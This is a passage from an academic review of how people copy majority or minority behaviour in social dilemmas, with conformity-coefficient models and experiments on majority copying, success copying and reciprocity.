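
With c = 2 and 80% of the population cooperating, the strongest majority copier cooperates with probability 0.896, compared with 0.8 for a proportional copier, and earns 0.19 less. A minority copier with D = −1 earns 0.19 more than the proportional copier. If only 20% cooperate, these differences reverse. Selection within a well-mixed population therefore favours whichever rule makes its user defect more often. It works against majority copying exactly when majority copying would support cooperation, though competition between groups may have the opposite effect.

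Punishment can restore the informational argument for copying the majority. If every defector pays a fine of 3, cooperators earn 1 more than defectors. In a population with 80% cooperators, a majority copier then earns about 0.1 more than a proportional copier. A newcomer who doesn't know about the fine can avoid it by copying the majority when most people cooperate, but this is a mistake if most still defect.

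In other games, whether copying the majority is the better rule can depend on the majority's size. In Skyrms's game, joining a majority of stag hunters is the better choice only above the tipping point of three-quarters. In the snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2, joining a majority of shovellers is the better choice only while they make up less than two-thirds of drivers. Above that share, copying the minority is better.

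Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) wrote that any effect of majority copying on group selection was a by-product. On that view, people may copy the majority in social dilemmas because doing so helps them in other situations, even if it leaves them worse off in the dilemmas. Suppose people use one copying rule for everything, and useful behaviours are as common as cooperation, with both above one-half. If a useful behaviour is worth v and a fraction d of people's choices are in donation games, majority copying benefits them overall when (1 − d)v is greater than dc. With v = 1 and c = 2, this holds when fewer than a third of their choices are in donation games. People who could tell the two situations apart would do better to copy the majority only where its behaviour is useful to them. Selection would then favour abandoning majority copying in social dilemmas when most people cooperate.

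## What people copy in experiments

To test experimentally whether people copy the majority only where it is useful to them, researchers first have to establish which copying rule a person is using. This is difficult because majority copying, a preference for one option and reciprocity can all lead people to do what most others do.

### Measuring a copying rule

The basic test is to show a learner different mixes of behaviour and record how often she adopts each one. Suppose she observes n role models and cooperates with probability P(j) when a majority of j cooperate. Rearranging Boyd and Richerson's formula gives the conformity coefficient for that majority:

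D(j) = n·P(j) − j.

If a participant cooperates 75% of the time when three of five role models do, D(3) is 5 × 0.75 − 3 = 0.75, which means majority copying. If she cooperates 55% of the time, D(3) is −0.25, which means minority copying. Researchers should therefore compare her cooperation rate with the frequency she saw, which is 60% here. Comparing her with someone who saw nobody's choices can show only that other people influence her.

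Asch's experiments are poorly suited to testing whether people copy the majority or the minority. *Conformists and Mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2007) re-examined one of them, in which between 1 and 15 actors unanimously misjudged the length of a line in front of a single real subject. The share of subjects who joined in the error was always smaller than the actors' share of the group, so the results do not show majority copying. They do not show minority copying either, because the subjects could see the right answer for themselves.

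A preference for one option can also be mistaken for majority copying. Suppose a learner copies one random role model but likes cooperating, so she still cooperates a fifth of the time when that person defects. If two of her three role models cooperate, she cooperates with probability 0.73, the same as a majority copier with D = 0.2. If only one cooperates, her probability is 0.47, compared with 0.27 for the majority copier. Researchers can detect her preference by testing both situations. They can also avoid the mistake by averaging how often she joins two cooperators (0.73) and how often she joins two defectors (0.53). The average is 0.63, slightly below the two-thirds expected under proportional copying.

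This check fails if researchers pool groups with different preferences. For example, suppose 70% cooperate in a group whose members like cooperating, and 30% cooperate in a group whose members like defecting just as much. A newcomer who learns in this way cooperates with probability 0.76 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. When the two groups are plotted together, they seem to show majority copying, although nobody in either group favours the majority.

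In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, Acerbi, Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) found the same problem in simulations. They tried eight ways of learning with no bias towards the majority, and two produced the S-shaped curve that researchers often treat as a sign of majority copying. In one, people preferred a particular behaviour. In the other, everyone copied at random from the same few people, for instance 5 in a population of 100. A subgroup that small tends to be more uniform than the population, so its most common behaviour spreads disproportionately. They recommend observing a control group that has nobody to copy, and checking whether people copy some individuals more than others.

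Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) defended the S-shaped curve in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) accepted some refinements in *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’* but maintained that their own findings still matter. The dispute is mostly about curves for whole populations, so experimenters can avoid much of the difficulty by controlling what each learner sees.

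In cooperation games, a player who cooperates after her partners have done so may be returning a favour rather than copying them, and a player who can see what others earn may be copying success. Experimenters can rule out both explanations by showing her the choices, but not the earnings, of people she will never play with.

### Choices outside social dilemmas

Efferson and colleagues' own experiment met most of these conditions. Seventy students in Zurich repeatedly chose between a red and a blue technology, one of which paid about 38 points on average and the other about 30. Thirty students saw what they earned after each choice. The other 40, the social learners, saw only how many of five players from the first group had just chosen each colour.

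In a questionnaire afterwards, 28 of the social learners said they had tended to follow the majority, one said she had followed the minority, and 11 said they had done neither. The 28 chose much as if they had joined the majority outright 38% of the time and otherwise copied one of the five players at random. Under this rule, a learner joins a three-to-two majority with probability 0.75 and a four-to-one majority with probability 0.88, so the rule is a form of majority copying. The 28 also occasionally chose a colour that none of the five players had chosen. On average, the other 12, whom Efferson and colleagues call mavericks, showed no notable response to how many players had chosen each colour. Individuals varied a good deal within both groups.

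A moderate share of mavericks could stop a population from becoming uniform. Suppose everyone learns from random samples of five, 70% of learners follow the majority as the 28 did, and 30% pick each colour half the time. The average learner then joins a three-to-two majority with probability 0.68 but a four-to-one majority with probability only 0.76, and the population moves to an even split. A majority can last only if mavericks make up less than a quarter of learners.

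Over each block of 25 choices in the Zurich experiment, the share of the five players who chose the better colour rose by about 30 percentage points. The majority was therefore usually right, and following it was a good strategy. The experiment does not show whether the social learners would have stopped following a majority that was usually wrong.

*What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space* (2022) addresses this question with 302 participants in Pune, India. The 236 social learners among them saw how many of six demonstrators had chosen each of two symbols. A signal also indicated whether the demonstrators were playing the same version of the game or one in which the other symbol paid more. The learners knew whether this signal was right 90%, 50% or 10% of the time.

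Learners followed the majority when a reliable signal indicated that the demonstrators were playing the same game as they were, and the minority when a reliable signal indicated a different game. They also followed the minority when the signal was "same" but usually wrong. They responded less clearly when the signal was "different" and usually wrong, even though this gave them as much reason to follow the majority as a reliable "same" signal did. The results were similar in a coordination game and in a task where each person's choice affected only her own payoff.

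The same person can therefore copy the majority in one situation and the minority in another. In Pune, about 68% of demonstrators had found the better symbol for their own game, so when the learner's game differed from theirs, the minority's choice was more likely to suit the learner. Learners did not need to like rare behaviour to follow the minority.

Claidière and colleagues ran an experiment outside the laboratory, at Edinburgh Zoo. Visitors answered questions about research by writing or drawing on cards, and could win a small prize. The researchers controlled what share of the 16 cards on display contained writing. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports the results from summer 2010, and the researchers repeated the experiment in 2011. The table gives the share of all usable answers that consisted wholly or mainly of writing.

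| Written cards on display | Written answers, 2010 | Written answers, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 36% |
| 25% | 61% | 50% |
| 50% | 69% | 67% |
| 75% | 78% | 81% |
| 100% | 93% | 81% |

Visitors wrote more when they saw more writing, but they also preferred writing to drawing. Averaging the responses to majorities of writing and of drawings removes the effect of this preference. In 2010, 78% of answers matched a 75% majority of written cards, and 39% matched a 75% majority of drawings. The average was 59% in 2010 and 66% in 2011. Both are below 75%, so visitors responded less strongly to the majority than proportional copiers would.

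Both papers describe the response as mainly linear. The line is nearly straight, but only about half as steep as under proportional copying, as would be expected if about half the visitors copied a random card and the others ignored the display. Claidière and colleagues reject a similar explanation, but their version assumes that visitors who do not copy always write. If those visitors write about three-quarters of the time, the mixture reproduces the straight line for 2011.

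Neither year gives good evidence of majority copying. The line curved slightly towards weak conformity in 2010 and towards hyper-conformity in 2011, and Claidière and colleagues suggest that these small effects may not be robust. Changing the quality of the displayed cards made no detectable difference. Most of the visitors they observed individually were children under 16, and the choice between writing and drawing had little consequence, so adults with more at stake might respond differently.

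### Success and frequency in social dilemmas

People readily copy success when they can find out about it. In *Models and Anti-Models*, Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2006) ran another experiment with two colours. The 42 social learners could ask which colour had just produced the highest payoff among five players, or which had produced the lowest. They asked about the highest roughly three-quarters of the time and then usually chose that colour. Overall, they picked the better colour 77% of the time. In a social dilemma, copying the highest earner should spread defection.

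To test this, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, first examined what information people look for. They had 200 people play several games in groups of five. Before each decision, players could pay a small fee for up to four pieces of information about the previous round. In 87% of requests, they asked for either the choices of all four other group members or the choices and payoffs of two. Of the 145 people who asked for information in all three social games, 69 focused on choices in every game and 23 focused on success in every game. The other 53 changed focus between games.

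A month later, 160 of the participants played a social dilemma for 20 rounds. The researchers formed 16 groups of people who focused on others' choices (frequency learners), 8 of people who focused on others' success (success learners), and 8 mixed groups. In the first round, before anyone had information about the others, frequency learners cooperated 36% of the time and success learners 35%. Over the whole game, groups of frequency learners cooperated significantly more than groups of success learners (p = 0.013) and earned more. Group type accounted for about a quarter of the variation in cooperation.

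People who looked at payoffs were more likely to switch if others had earned much more by doing the opposite. This was true whether they had just cooperated or defected.

People who looked at frequencies were more likely to keep cooperating when more of the others had cooperated. But if they had just defected, they switched to cooperation about 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw, so they did not behave like majority copiers. At that rate, a group of five defectors would have 1.75 cooperators on average in the next round, whereas in most models of copying, universal defection is permanent.

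Simulations with simplified versions of these responses reproduced the difference between the groups. This supports the theoretical result that cooperation does better when people rely less on success copying, but it does not show that majority copying in particular helps. Since van den Berg and colleagues sorted people by their habits instead of assigning them a way of learning, the groups could also have differed in other ways. But both groups cooperated almost equally in the first round, so a difference in general willingness to cooperate is an unlikely explanation.

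In *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021) gave players information for free. They had 286 people play online in groups of four for six rounds. In each round, each player put between 0 and 10 units into a pot, which the game doubled and divided equally. In the prisoner's dilemma version, each unit returned only half a unit to the person who gave it. In the snowdrift version, nobody received points for the round if the pot contained fewer than 10 units, so players had a reason to give when their contribution was needed to reach that total.

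In each version, some players could see the group's average contribution and the contributions of the highest earner and the winner of an earlier quiz. The others saw none of this. Average contributions stayed around 6 units over the rounds in all four conditions.

Watson and colleagues compared eight statistical models of these contributions. They weighted each model by how well it was expected to predict new data, with the weights adding up to 100%. The two best models included copying the highest earner and had a combined weight of 61%. The four models that included conformity had a combined weight of 10%, less than the 14% for the model without any social learning. The evidence for copying the highest earner was still weak, because the best model scored only 1.7 points better than the model without social learning, and the standard error of that difference was 3.3.

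Access to information about others seemed to lower contributions slightly, with an estimated effect of −0.58 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval −1.14 to −0.04). Playing the snowdrift version instead of the prisoner's dilemma had an estimated effect of +0.39, but the interval, from −0.15 to 0.94, included zero. The researchers then simulated what would happen if people kept learning from each other as they had in the experiment. In the simulations, contributions settled at about 5.7 units, because people's general willingness to contribute mattered far more than whom they copied. Cooperation collapsed only when this willingness changed according to what people earned.

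The study is a limited test of majority copying because it measured conformity as a response to the group's average contribution, but people may favour clusters of common values. Players could also see exactly what the highest earner had done, so they may have had little reason to rely on what was common.

Contributions can also fall without any copying if people learn from their own earnings. In a repeated public goods game with 616 Swiss participants, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated information about other players' decisions from information about a player's own payoffs. They concluded that self-interested learning mattered more than matching others' cooperation. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* describes a similar pattern across 237 public goods games, in which people learned to defect faster when it was easier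 to find out that defecting paid best. A decline in contributions is therefore evidence of success copying only if the experiment rules out learning from one's own payoffs.

### Returning favours

People may cooperate with a partner because the partner has cooperated with them (reciprocity) or because others have cooperated with the partner (conformity). *Reciprocity Outperforms Conformity to Promote Cooperation* compares the two. Participants returned cooperation and also copied how others had treated a partner on several earlier occasions, but reciprocity influenced them more. Concern for their reputation explained part of the conformity.

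Watson and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people's donations followed those of a group they did not belong to. Direct reciprocity cannot explain this, because the donors had received nothing from that group. These findings show that other people's cooperation can encourage cooperation without an exchange of favours, but they do not show that people exaggerate the majority. If part of the effect depends on reputation, it may be weaker when nobody is watching.

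### Standing out for a reward

People may also conform more or less depending on who will judge them. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2025), in *Strategic Conformity or Anti-Conformity to Avoid Punishment and Attract Reward*, studied how people choose when an evaluator will select someone for a reward, such as a promotion, or a punishment, such as a layoff. Their experiments covered questions of fact, taste and creativity. To predict what participants would have chosen independently, they used transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. They could then tell whether other people's choices had moved a participant towards the common option or away from it.

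People conformed more when they might be punished and less when they might be rewarded. In some circumstances, people hoping for a reward deliberately chose differently from others. According to the Santa Fe Institute, people had more freedom to do this in matters of taste and creativity. But standing out was often not the best way to influence the evaluators, who cared much more about whether a person's choices resembled their own.

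In this study, anti-conformity means moving away from others relative to one's own independent choice, which differs from adopting a common behaviour at a rate below its frequency. Participants also did not choose between cooperating and defecting. If punishment also makes people follow the majority more closely in social dilemmas, it could support a norm of cooperation both through this effect and by lowering the payoff from defecting. Where people punish cooperators, it would strengthen a norm of defection by increasing conformity and lowering the payoff from cooperating.

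### How well the models describe people

The clearest evidence of majority copying comes from the Zurich experiment, where 70% of social learners said they followed the majority, and their choices largely matched what they said. They had no other information to guide them. When people in social dilemmas could also see payoffs, the evidence for majority copying was weak or absent. Yet in van den Berg and colleagues' experiment, three times as many people consistently looked at others' choices as consistently looked at others' success. Many people are therefore interested in what is common, but this does not always lead them to copy the majority disproportionately.

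A general preference for rare behaviour seems uncommon. Only one of the 40 social learners in Zurich reported following the minority, and learners in Pune did so mainly when they had reason to expect it to benefit them. Many people respond to majorities less strongly than proportional copiers would, as the zoo visitors did, and this alone can keep a population mixed. But the weaker response may only mean that some of them ignore what others do. The evidence for proportional copying is also indirect, since a straight response line can come from a mixture of people who copy and people who don't.

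These differences between people are a problem for models in which everyone uses the same rule. The Pune results are also evidence against a fixed conformity coefficient, because learners there switched from copying the majority to copying the minority when they had reason to think the majority's choice would not suit them. Few of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether people's copying habits change with experience, although the habits were fairly stable over a month in van den Berg and colleagues' study.

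Two further assumptions fit badly with how people behaved in that study's social dilemma. Most models treat cooperation and defection alike, but players responded to the number of cooperators only if they had just cooperated themselves. Most models also assume that people never adopt a behaviour they have not seen, but defectors often returned to cooperation even when nobody else was cooperating. If 35% of defectors switch to cooperation in each round and 35% of cooperators switch to defection, the group tends towards half cooperators whatever the starting share, whereas in many models of majority copying the starting share determines the outcome.
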